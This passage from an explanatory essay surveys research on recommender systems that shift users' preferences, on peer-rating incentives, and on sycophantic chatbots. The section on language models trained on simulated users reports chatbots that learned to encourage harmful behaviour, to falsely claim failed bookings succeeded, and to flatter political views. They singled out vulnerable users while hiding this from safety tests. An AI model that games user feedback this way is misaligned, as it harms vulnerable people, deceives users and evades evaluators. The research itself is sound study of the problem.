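The company also needs to decide which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues pick two reference points that they consider fairly safe and treat large departures from them as suspect, without trying to define a good change. The reference points are the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would develop with randomly chosen recommendations, which they call natural preference shifts. They score the items a user chooses by the user's current preferences and by each of the two reference points, then train the recommender on the sum of the three scores.

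The gossip feed shows why this helps. Over ten days, shifting the user's taste earns 7.2 clicks. By the original taste, gossip is worth 0.3 clicks a day, or 3.0 in total, so shifting scores 7.2 + 3.0 = 10.2. Leaving the user alone scores 6.0 + 6.0 = 12.0. With these numbers and equal weights, leaving the user alone beats a completed shift by 1.8, however long the period is.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose choices were less random when they held certain preferences, so recommenders could get more engagement from users with those preferences. They compared recommenders that optimised only for immediate engagement with ones that used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a longer period.

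| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-term, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement and concentrated users' preferences around one point. What users ended up choosing had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. The short-term recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, but less strongly, so a short horizon reduces the problem without removing it.

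The penalty raised the sum from 6.33 to 16.05. This was expected because the penalised recommender had trained on that sum. More informatively, the penalty also raised the sum from 3.36 to 15.52 when the recommender trained only on the learned model of users. But it cut the long-term recommender's engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but it might matter to a company that sells advertising. The researchers also built the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they assumed a known rule for how preferences turn into choices, which no company has for its real users.

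### Preferences about preferences

People often want their tastes to change. Someone may take up opera hoping to grow fond of it, and a recommender that kept their preferences fixed would get in the way. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this problem with initial preferences, which is one reason they added the second reference point. Krueger and colleagues similarly distinguish removing a system's incentive to change people from giving it an incentive to keep them the same. The first is often better, because people also change their minds in response to good arguments.

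Ashton and Franklin (2022) object to the second reference point too. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, they call the idea of penalising the wrong kind of change promising but its execution "lacking", because a random feed doesn't show which changes a person would welcome. They argue that a system can only find that out by learning people's meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, may enjoy a film and wish they didn't. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. The meal-kit founder might likewise hate reading about costs and wish to mind it less. A chatbot that gradually got the founder used to cost tables would then be changing a preference in the way the founder wanted.

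People also care about how the change happens. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could tell users the likely effect of a recommendation and ask for consent first, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. It could also show users what it has inferred about their tastes and let them correct it. Both ideas suit the gossip feed, where few users would agree to three dull days in order to become keener on gossip.

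Asking for consent requires a good forecast of how each recommendation will change each user, a difficult prediction that Carroll and colleagues attempted in simulation. Meta-preferences can also be influenced. Ashton and Franklin think they are more stable than ordinary preferences, but concede that a recommender could change the meta-preference first and then change the preference with the user's approval. If people click more once they feel proud of liking gossip, optimising for clicks rewards making them proud of it.

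### Language models trained on simulated users

A feed can only choose among existing items, whereas a chatbot can write something new for each person. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to see whether they would learn feedback gaming. Feedback gaming means getting good feedback by influencing the person who gives it instead of serving that person better.

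The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developers had already trained to avoid harmful replies. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and other language models rated its replies on the users' behalf. The researchers then updated the model using a training method designed for separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. They used about 128,000 different opening situations of four kinds.

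| Setting | The simulated user's situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy-style conversation | Wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking help | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error | Claim that the booking succeeded, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on an action | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
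| Political questions | Reveals an opinion in the question | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme, and they also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Only some of them involve changing the user, though. In the therapy and political settings, the user already wanted approval and the chatbot learned to supply it, which is an extreme form of sycophancy. The advice setting comes closest to the gossip feed, because the chatbot first influenced what the user did and was then rewarded. Williams and colleagues designed this setting so that users who took the harmful action enjoyed it and then rated the chatbot more highly, which they describe as unrealistic.

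Assuming that everyone in a therapy-style conversation rewards bad advice would also be unrealistic, so the researchers made most users give a thumbs-up only to sound advice. A minority gave one to encouragement, and their background notes suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when this minority was 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and behave properly with everyone else. It did so even when the notes didn't describe these users as gullible, as long as something set them apart.

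Being a small share of users does little to protect vulnerable users. If they make up 2% of users, the average reward is 0.98 × (reward from most users) + 0.02 × (reward from vulnerable users). A chatbot that can't distinguish the two groups has to behave in a way that compromises between them, and the majority has far more influence on that compromise. Once it can distinguish them, it can maximise each term separately, so treating the majority well no longer limits how it treats the rest. Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way because the chatbot usually has no information about the individual who will rate it.

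Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the chatbots' scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Those tests were already poor at finding the problem. Many of the manipulative chatbots scored about the same as the original model, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the difference in scores disappeared. Testers who don't resemble vulnerable users see only the chatbots' good behaviour.

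The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter was less likely to catch. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

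The experiment involved no real users, and its conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried to optimise over up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much. The experiment therefore showed that chatbots can learn to game feedback quickly, but not that they learn to work towards changing someone over weeks. For evidence from real people, the researchers cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF led models to mislead human raters about factual and coding questions.

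### Experiments on real feeds

Freitas-Groff asked for empirical evidence of Russell's claim, but distinguished changing what people want from changing what they know, which makes such evidence hard to find. In Freitas-Groff's example, introducing someone to a new YouTube channel may make their next clicks easier to predict, but this could be because they now know about the channel, not because they want anything different. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, a field experiment on the film site MovieLens, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) found that recommendations changed what people watched partly by changing their beliefs about films they hadn't seen. But experiments in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013) found that displaying a recommendation pulled viewers' own ratings towards it, and more strongly when they thought the system was reliable.

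Most of the larger experiments measure political attitudes. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 8,883 people on a site they built to resemble YouTube. In three of them, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more. Some participants got recommendations in which three of every four videos took the same side as the one they had just watched, while others got an equal split.

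The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but barely changed their attitudes. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. Nearly all the effects on policy views were too small to distinguish from zero, and the exceptions were 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. A fourth experiment, which showed some people increasingly extreme videos, also found no substantial changes. But the average session lasted 23 minutes, and the gossip feed would still be losing clicks at that point. Liu and colleagues say that they can't rule out effects from long exposure or on small, vulnerable groups, which are the two most worrying cases in the theory and the simulations.

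*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) tested a close equivalent of Carroll and colleagues' reference point, the random recommender, on an Indian video platform. For a month, 2 million randomly chosen users received random posts while 6 million kept their personalised feeds. Users with random feeds spent 35% less time on the platform and saw 27% fewer posts that were abusive towards minorities, but they became 18% more likely to share such a post when they saw one. Their political attitudes did not differ detectably from those of other users, and the survey was large enough to rule out a difference of 5 percentage points.

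Kalra concludes that people's existing tastes drive what they do online more than exposure does. This is evidence against the idea that feeds can easily change their users. It is weaker evidence about where those tastes came from, because the users had been on the platform before the experiment. If a personalised feed had already changed them, and the change lasted, a month without it would have produced much the same results. The users most affected also spent more time on other apps, which may have had personalised feeds too.

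*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 X users to use either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

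The algorithm had led people to follow more conservative activists, and Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the effect is lopsided because people keep following these accounts after the algorithm is switched off. The two groups had initially chosen different feeds, so they may also differ in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not change in either group. Still, this is the best evidence that a deployed feed can change its users in ways that persist after its algorithm is switched off. Experiments that only switch an algorithm off can therefore miss such changes.

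Researchers can also move people's feelings deliberately. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed how many hostile political posts 1,256 users of X saw over ten days. Users felt warmer towards the other party when they saw fewer of these posts and colder when they saw more. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months with 9,386 participants. On average, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. These effects are small. The researchers also chose the rankings to improve relations between the parties, whereas a commercial feed's algorithm would have to find profitable changes by itself.

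### Whether change pays, and whether users become predictable

The gossip feed shifts tastes because the new taste earns more clicks. On real platforms, the relationship between engagement and influence is less consistent. The rankings tested by Stray and colleagues reduced daily use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes and of Reddit by 0.2, but increased use of X by 0.32. In an eight-week experiment with 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky, a feed that gave less room to extreme and very frequent posters cut exposure to toxic content without spoiling people's enjoyment (Northwestern University, 2026). *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, by Facebook researchers, reports that a recommender can make users' preferences diverge in simulation. In a large experiment on real users, however, measures to counter this effect could raise engagement, so a feed that pushes tastes too far may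 simply be a worse product.

None of these field experiments measured whether users became more predictable, so Russell's claim about deployed systems remains unproven. The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues comes closest, but a person with more conservative views is not necessarily easier to predict. The experiment also does not show that X's algorithm promoted conservative posts because doing so would make later clicks easier to get.

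A platform's own records can't show whether its feed has made users more predictable, because its predictions also improve as it collects more data about people who haven't changed. A proper test would randomly assign new users to a feed optimised for either months of engagement or same-day clicks. Some months later, the researchers would show both groups the same random posts and train a new prediction program on an equal amount of data from each. They would also have to bring back the people who had quit, because a feed that had driven away its least predictable users would otherwise seem to have changed the ones who stayed.

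## How people learn to give the answer that is expected

A feed can change what people want, for example by turning a viewer of documentaries into a fan of gossip. People can also keep their tastes and opinions and change only what they say, because one answer brings a greater reward than another. The clearest example is a game in which two strangers score points by giving the same answer.

### Matching a stranger

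In the ESP game, which the computer scientist Luis von Ahn created in the early 2000s, two players who can't communicate see the same picture and type words that describe it. Once both have typed the same word, they score and move on to the next picture. People played for fun, and the matching words became labels for the pictures. *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) reports that more than 100 million images were labelled this way. Researchers use the term output agreement for any scheme that rewards people when their answers match another person's. Such schemes are useful when nobody has a correct answer to check against.

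Suppose the picture shows a woodcock, and one player recognises it. She thinks her partner will type "woodcock" with probability 0.3 and "bird" with probability 0.7. If a match earns one point, "woodcock" earns her 0.3 points on average and "bird" earns 0.7. She is certain that "woodcock" is correct, and it is more useful to a search engine, but neither fact affects her score. A designer could award more points for specific labels, and she would prefer "woodcock" if matching on it earned more than about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as many points as matching on "bird". The real game lets players type several words, but the first match ends the picture, so two players who both start with "bird" never get to type "woodcock".

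Waggoner and Chen find that such a scheme can reliably collect only common knowledge, which means things that both players know, both know that both know, and so on without end. Two birdwatchers paired at random may both recognise the woodcock. But neither knows that the other has, so "woodcock" is not common knowledge between them, although "bird" probably is.

In their model, each player sorts the possible pictures into groups that the player can tell apart. An expert sorts birds by species, while a novice only separates birds from other things. Common knowledge corresponds to the most detailed sorting that both players can always carry out. Waggoner and Chen prove that output agreement always has an equilibrium in which both players give the correct answer at that level of detail. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by departing alone. This one is strict,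 meaning that a player who departs alone does worse, because the players' answers always match in this equilibrium and changing one loses the match.

Some pairs do better than this. If each birdwatcher thought the other would probably type "woodcock", both would type it. But the designer can't count on that, and Waggoner and Chen prove that no other scheme can guarantee more than common knowledge either, unless it can verify answers or assumes something about what the participants know. If an expert is paired with a novice who can't tell a woodcock from a snipe, the novice answers the same way for both birds. Because the payment depends only on the two players' answers, the answer that pays the expert best for a woodcock also pays best for a snipe, so the expert has no financial reason to distinguish them. More elaborate payment rules can collect more, but only by adding assumptions.

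Trying to match a partner's answer can even lead two people to report the opposite of what they both saw. Waggoner and Chen give an abstract example whose numbers also fit business pitches. Two raters label each pitch "sound" or "flawed" and earn a point if their labels match. One rater is an accountant who notices every flaw but can't tell which ones are obvious to others.

| Kind of pitch | Share of pitches | What the accountant sees | What the other rater sees |
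| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | 40% | No flaw | No flaw |
| Hidden flaw | 35% | A flaw | No flaw |
| Obvious flaw | 25% | A flaw | A flaw |

Suppose the other rater starts out honest. When she sees no flaw, the pitch is sound with probability 0.40/0.75, or 53%, so she labels it "sound". When the accountant sees a flaw, the other rater has missed it with probability 0.35/0.60, or 58%, so "sound" is more likely to match her label. He therefore labels every pitch "sound". Once she realises this, she does the same, even when the flaw is obvious. For a quarter of all pitches, both raters now see a flaw and still answer "sound", and neither can gain by being the first to return to honest labels.

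This doesn't happen with every kind of question. Waggoner and Chen prove that the same kind of reasoning leads raters to the common-knowledge estimate when they estimate an average, such as yearly snowfall, and lose money in proportion to the square of the gap between their answers. For questions about the most likely outcome, no output agreement scheme can guarantee that raters will reach the common-knowledge answer.

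### Matching without looking

If both players typed "bird" for every picture, they would always match, but the labels would be worthless. Waggoner and Chen call this an uninformative equilibrium and show that it is practically impossible to avoid in schemes that can't verify answers. Google ran its own version of the ESP game from 2006 to 2011. Within weeks of the launch, some players were typing words such as "carcinoma" and "congenita" whatever the picture showed. Other players saw these answers at the end of a round and began to copy them, until Google filtered the words out.

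Even more sophisticated schemes often don't pay the most for honest answers. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that compare people's reports and are designed to make honesty an equilibrium, but the honest equilibrium typically doesn't have the highest expected payoff (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016, *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*).

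*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested what people report when they can choose their answer, using a game with almost 2,000 online workers. Players imagined they were children collecting sweets from one of two houses. One house gave out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and both otherwise gave out gummy bears. Each player secretly received one sweet and then told a clown which kind it was. The instructions made clear that players could claim either kind.

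In one version, groups of three played 20 rounds. A player earned $1.50 for a round if their claim matched that of another randomly chosen player, and $0.10 if it didn't. Honest players would match 63% of the time, earning about $0.98 a round on average. Players who all claimed gummy bears every time would earn $1.50. By the end, 36% of the groups had settled on gummy bears and fewer than 4% on honesty. Players couldn't talk to each other, but gummy bears were slightly more common, at 55% of sweets, and this was enough for groups to coordinate. In the exit survey, players said they chose gummy bears deliberately for that reason.

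Gao and colleagues also tried two payment rules that removed or heavily penalised unanimous claims. Few groups then settled on a fixed set of claims, and none settled on honesty. When the researchers instead paid a flat $0.90 a round, two-thirds of players were honest throughout. Those players were alone and didn't see anyone else's claims, so the payment was not the only difference. Honesty also took no effort, since they only had to name a sweet. Checking the costs in a business plan does take effort, and flat pay gives a rater no extra reason to do it.

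### When raters have to agree

People can also gradually stop labelling honestly. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) considers people who have a detailed impression of something but can report only "high" or "low". For example, graders might pass or fail essays and earn a point for matching another grader. Each grader's impression is the essay's true quality plus a personal error. Quality and error are both random numbers that average zero and have the same spread. The teacher sets the pass mark at 0.1, slightly above average.

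A grader whose impression is 0.11 should pass the essay. But part of that impression is probably error, so the best guess at another grader's impression is only half as high, about 0.055, which is below the mark. The other grader has about a 48% chance of passing the essay, so the first is more likely to match by failing it. When graders close to the line reason like this, the mark they actually apply rises to perhaps 0.13. The same reasoning then applies to essays just above 0.13, and the mark keeps rising until every essay fails. If the teacher sets the mark slightly below average, it falls until every essay passes. Only a mark of exactly zero, the average, is an equilibrium, and even a slight error starts it drifting.

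People who compare chatbot answers would face a similar incentive if a company paid them for agreeing with each other, or stopped hiring those who often disagreed. Frongillo and colleagues write that output agreement "remains popular because of its simplicity", and mention data labelling and peer grading as typical uses for schemes in which answers can't be verified. Their remark is general and isn't evidence that any AI company pays its raters this way.

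The incentive would also depend on whom the raters had to match. Checking them against specialists' existing answers rewards accuracy, as long as the specialists are right, while checking them against each other rewards guessing what the others will choose. If a rater prefers an unusual slogan for the meal-kit company but expects three in four colleagues to choose a familiar one, the rater has a reason to choose the familiar one too. The comparisons will then make typicality bias look stronger than it is, and a reward model trained on them would exaggerate the raters' liking for familiar text.

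### Writing for an AI judge

Players of the ESP game know what earns points, but job applicants assessed by an AI have to guess. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) report twelve studies of these guesses, with 13,342 participants. People who expected an AI to assess them presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than people who expected a human.

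In one experiment, 513 people imagined applying to a college and reported on seven-point scales how they would approach an unspecified task. Those with an AI assessor averaged 6.00 for analytical thinking and 4.20 for intuitive thinking, compared with 5.59 and 4.82 for those with a human assessor. The AI group also believed much more strongly that their assessor cared about analytical qualities, although nobody had told them so.

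Another experiment included people who described themselves without any assessor, as a rough measure of how they normally see themselves. Their average score for analytical thinking was 5.42. The average was 5.60 with a human assessor and 5.85 with an AI assessor, so people adapted to both but more to the AI. Participants came back at least four days later, and many had a different assessor the second time. Those who switched to an AI described themselves as more analytical than they had the first time, and those who switched to a human described themselves as less analytical.

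The researchers used these answers to calculate who would get a job. If an employer accepted only people who scored above 6, then 27% of participants would pass with an AI assessor but not with a human one. The cut-off was an example, and nobody won or lost a job. Some people near the cut-off may also have crossed it because their answers varied between sessions. Other cut-offs gave similar patterns, though, and the result shows that a modest average shift can change whether people close to a threshold pass.

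People have nothing at stake when they simply describe themselves, so Goergen and colleagues also ran experiments in which participants competed for places in a real research pool. Participants ranked eight of their own qualities, four analytical and four intuitive. Their score was the sum of the ranks they gave the analytical qualities. It could range from 10, if those qualities filled the top four places, to 26, if they filled the bottom four, with 18 meaning no overall preference.

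| Experiment | Median with a human assessor | Median with an AI assessor | Median in a third condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic version | 18 | 16 | None |
| Third group first wrote why their idea of the AI might be wrong | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| Third group first wrote why an AI might value intuition | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| In the third group, an AI assessed first and a human made the final decision | 20 | 18 | 19 |

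The middle two experiments are good evidence that beliefs about the AI cause the effect. A short writing exercise that challenged these beliefs removed the effect in one experiment and reversed it in the other. The effect could therefore change as people's beliefs about AI change. For example, someone who has spent a year talking to a warm, chatty assistant may not expect an AI to be interested only in logic.

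The evidence from real job applications is weaker. Goergen and colleagues advertised two event-planning jobs on the freelancing site Upwork, identical except that one mentioned an AI assessor and the other a human recruiter. Among the 278 applicants, those told about the AI rated themselves 4.41 on average on a scale from intuitive to analytical, compared with 4.02 for those told about the recruiter, but the site didn't allow proper random assignment.

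People with AI assessors also described themselves as less creative and less willing to take risks. The University of St.Gallen's press release *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025) warns of a loss of diversity in thinking styles and quotes de Bellis as saying that "we become what we believe AI wants to see". The experiments show only that people describe themselves that way while an AI is assessing them, and that they change the description when the assessor changes.

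*When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) reports a November 2024 study in which 208 online workers wrote captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 photographs. Half expected ChatGPT to judge their captions, and half expected a graduate student to do so. They all knew that the judge would look for interesting, effortful and accurate captions, and that each caption in the top 30% for its photograph would earn a dollar.

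| | ChatGPT as judge | Human judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average length in characters | 251 | 229 |
| Average time per caption | 85 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 20.1% | 10.4% |
| Average grade from ChatGPT, out of 9 | 6.05 | 6.32 |
| Average grade from human graders, out of 9 | 5.07 | 4.97 |

Almog and colleagues conclude that people write more, but less well, for an AI judge. The finding of lower quality depends on comparing captions of equal length. Without that adjustment, ChatGPT gave lower grades to the captions written for it, but human graders gave them slightly higher grades. Among captions of equal length, both gave higher grades to those written for a human, by between 12% and 21% of a standard deviation. But the AI judge also changed how long the captions were, and longer captions may have been better because they described more of the photograph. The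 result is good evidence that people write differently for an AI, but weaker evidence that they write worse.

The workers also seem to have misjudged what their graders wanted. Almog and colleagues suggest that those writing for a human kept their captions short because they expected a person to like concise writing. But an extra 100 characters raised the human graders' scores by about one point and ChatGPT's by only half a point. Pasted text, which the researchers used as a sign of outside help, doesn't explain the difference in length, because captions without it were also longer when ChatGPT was the grader. People may care more about a human's opinion. When asked how happy a high score would make them, apart from the money, workers with a human grader answered 4.41 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.09 for those graded by ChatGPT.

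Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) study such mistakes mathematically in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*. In their model, people know that an algorithm is scoring them but misjudge how much weight it gives to each feature, so they put too much effort into some features and too little into others. This can help or harm the company that uses the algorithm. Suppose a program that scores business pitches gives most weight to profit margins, but the meal-kit founder thinks it rewards the word "platform". The founder will polish the wording instead of fixing the $4 loss. If the founder wrongly thinks the program gives most weight to margins, they might fix the loss and save the business.

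### Teaching an AI and being predicted by one

People also change their answers when an AI is learning from them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the split. Participants responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10, some from a person and some from an AI. Half knew that their choices would train an AI they would encounter in a later session, and a picture of a webcam reminded them of this.

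Participants who were training the AI rejected offers of $3 or less more often than other participants did, but responded to offers of $4 or more in the same way. A second experiment found the same behaviour in people who knew that only others would meet the AI, so self-interest can't fully explain it. However, rejecting a $3 offer could cost a participant at most 15 cents, because the bonus was 5% of their share in one randomly chosen round.

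The participants were trying to change the AI's behaviour, not match it, so this isn't conformity, but it does mean that training data can misrepresent how people normally act. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) extended the work to five experiments. They found that participants who had trained the AI in the first session still behaved differently in a later one, even though they knew their answers would no longer train anything, and concluded that the new behaviour had become habitual.

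The behaviour persisted in the same game, so people may have repeated their earlier choices just to be consistent. They may also not have been thinking about future consequences at all, as Kool comments in Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Rejecting unfair offers is a common reaction, and the mention of training might only have made it stronger.

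Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, studied people who thought an AI had predicted their behaviour. Their experiments, with 1,305 participants, used Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A contains $1, and Box B contains either $3 or nothing. The participant can take both boxes or only Box B. An AI has supposedly put $3 in Box B only if it predicted that the participant would take that box alone. The contents are fixed before the participant chooses, so taking both boxes always yields $1 more than taking only Box B.

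In the main experiment, between 42% and 45% of participants took only Box B when they wrongly thought an AI had made a prediction, compared with 15% when they thought chance had determined the contents. Another group played five rounds in which the supposed AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, so anyone who took only Box B got nothing. In the last round, 31% still took only Box B.

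Naito and Shirado suggest that these participants treated their own choice as evidence of what the AI had predicted. They might have reasoned that the AI fills Box B for the kind of person who leaves the dollar behind. But participants rated the AI's accuracy at only about 62% on average. At that accuracy, by this reasoning, Box B alone is worth 0.62 × $3 = $1.86 and both boxes are worth $1 + 0.38 × $3 = $2.14. Box B alone is the better choice only if the accuracy is above two-thirds. Participants who left the dollar behind did not rate the AI as significantly more accurate than those who took it did, so the explanation is incomplete.

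The participants gave up money to act in the way they hoped the AI had predicted. They didn't know its actual prediction, so they weren't following it. People also do this when a human makes the prediction. In hypothetical stories about job interviews and similar decisions, they made the equivalent choice in 37% of cases when a human expert had made a prediction and 27% when an AI had.

### Likes as rewards

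Outside experiments, the most familiar reward for saying the right thing is a like on social media. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, a study from 2021, analysed four large sets of online data to see whether people respond to likes in the way that theories of reward learning predict. In the simplest of these theories, a person has an expectation of reward and corrects it after each result:

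new expectation = old expectation + α × (reward received − old expectation),

where α, between 0 and 1, is the speed of learning. If the founder expects 10 likes for a post about meal kits and gets 20, then with α = 0.2 the expectation rises to 12. Models based on this idea could account for people's posting behaviour. In an accompanying experiment, changing the rate of rewards changed how long people waited before posting, as the model predicted.

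The experiment concerns when people post, but the same learning rule could also affect what they post, and so lead to conformity. If posts that share the group's view earned 20 likes and dissenting posts earned five, people would gradually learn to expect more likes from agreeing. The paper mentions a similar argument, that likes encourage people to express moral outrage and so contribute to polarisation.

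### What ordinary chatbot use might teach

There is no comparable evidence that ordinary chatbot use trains people to say what the system expects, or that such a habit would carry over to conversations with people. Most of the experiments involve strategic self-presentation, in which people adjust their answers because a judge controls a place or a payment. The lasting change that Treiman and colleagues found comes closest to a habit, but they tested for it only in the game where people had learned it.

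An agreeable chatbot may not have this effect, because if it praises every version of the meal-kit plan, the founder gains nothing by choosing one over another. The pressure to conform comes from systems that reward some answers more than others, such as programs that grade essays or rank job applications. A chatbot could still do this less obviously, for example by giving longer responses to conventional ideas than to odd ones. To test whether users develop a habit of conforming, researchers could vary which ideas a chatbot responds to warmly, then see what its users propose to a human colleague several weeks later.

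### Hiding an opinion from the chatbot

Some people instead try to stop the chatbot from agreeing with them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* examines 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, written between July and December 2025. Many users recognised sycophancy from stock compliments at the start of a reply. Others tested for it. One person who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up deliberately proposed weak business ideas and reported that it supported them all. Other users asked the same question in different ways to see whether the answer changed, or checked the answer against other chatbots, search results and books.

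Users who noticed the problem tried several ways around it, including asking neutral questions. One user advised against telling the chatbot that you felt ill after eating a banana and then asking whether bananas might be an allergen, because it would favour that explanation. The user suggested asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas instead. Similarly, the meal-kit founder could present the costs as somebody else's and ask what is wrong with them. This withholds the opinion that the chatbot might otherwise endorse, but it can also withhold useful information, since feeling ill after eating a banana is relevant to whether you have an allergy.

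Other users wrote permanent instructions telling ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning or act as a critic. By a rough keyword count, about 8% of the discussions concerned such instructions. Some users thought the instructions made the answers less intelligent. Telling ChatGPT to criticise could also make it disagree without substance. Users who didn't want to write instructions learned to skip the compliments, switched to another chatbot, or stopped asking for personal advice and kept to practical tasks.

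These are users' own accounts, and the study didn't test whether their methods worked. People who discuss sycophancy on Reddit have already noticed it, so their posts are weak evidence about users who haven't. Their advice does show that people learn how to phrase things for a chatbot. One user found that instructions starting with "Be" instead of "You are" made ChatGPT sound much more like a machine, and another thought it followed positive instructions better than prohibitions. These users changed their wording to suit the system, but they did so to get less flattering answers.

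## Why agreement can mislead a careful reasoner

The Reddit users who hid their opinions from ChatGPT were trying to stop it from choosing evidence to please them. Evidence chosen that way can mislead even someone who dislikes flattery and reasons correctly from what they read, if they misjudge how the chatbot chose it.

### Examples chosen to fit

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. It uses odds, so someone who is 60% sure of a hypothesis has odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, in its favour. The rule is

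new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ its probability if the hypothesis is false).

Suppose the meal-kit founder is 60% sure that most meal-kit companies become profitable as they grow, and asks a chatbot for examples. Suppose also that 80% of growing companies become profitable if the founder is right, and 40% if not. A profitable company is then twice as likely to turn up if the founder is right, so each one doubles the odds that the hypothesis is true.

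| Profitable companies mentioned | Odds, if the examples are a fair sample | Confidence, if the examples are a fair sample | Confidence, if the chatbot chose them to fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.5 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 3 | 75% | 60% |
| 3 | 12 | 92% | 60% |
| 5 | 48 | 98% | 60% |

The 98% is correct if the chatbot picked five companies at random. But if it searched for profitable ones because of what the founder had said, it could have found five whether the hypothesis is true or false. The evidence is then equally probable either way, so the ratio is 1 and the founder should still be only 60% sure, even if all five examples are true.

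If the chatbot chooses examples to fit the founder's hypothesis half the time and at random otherwise, the probability that it mentions a profitable company is 0.9 if the founder is right and 0.7 if not. Five profitable companies then justify 84% confidence in the hypothesis. An unprofitable company would still count fully against it, because the chatbot mentions one only when it picks at random.

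Batista and Griffiths (2026) generalise this argument in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. In their model, a user settles on a hypothesis *h*\* and tells the chatbot, which responds with examples *d*. An unbiased chatbot draws its examples from the world, and with enough of them the user arrives at the hypothesis that fits the world best. A sycophantic chatbot draws them from *p*(*d* | *h*\*), the distribution examples would have if *h*\* were true. The user takes them for a fair sample, applies Bayes' rule and becomes more confident in *h*\*, whether or not it is true.

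Batista and Griffiths also prove that these conversations leave the average belief of a large group unchanged, provided that people state each hypothesis in proportion to their confidence in it. If 100 founders are each 60% sure that growth brings profit, 60 would tell the chatbot that it does and 40 that it doesn't. After enough examples, about 60 would be almost certain that it does and about 40 that it doesn't. Their average confidence would still be 60%, so a survey that reported only the average would show no effect.

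The argument doesn't depend on why the chatbot is agreeable. The cause could be its training or, as Cheng and Reshidi propose, users' habit of checking mainly the answers that surprise them.

### A test with number sequences

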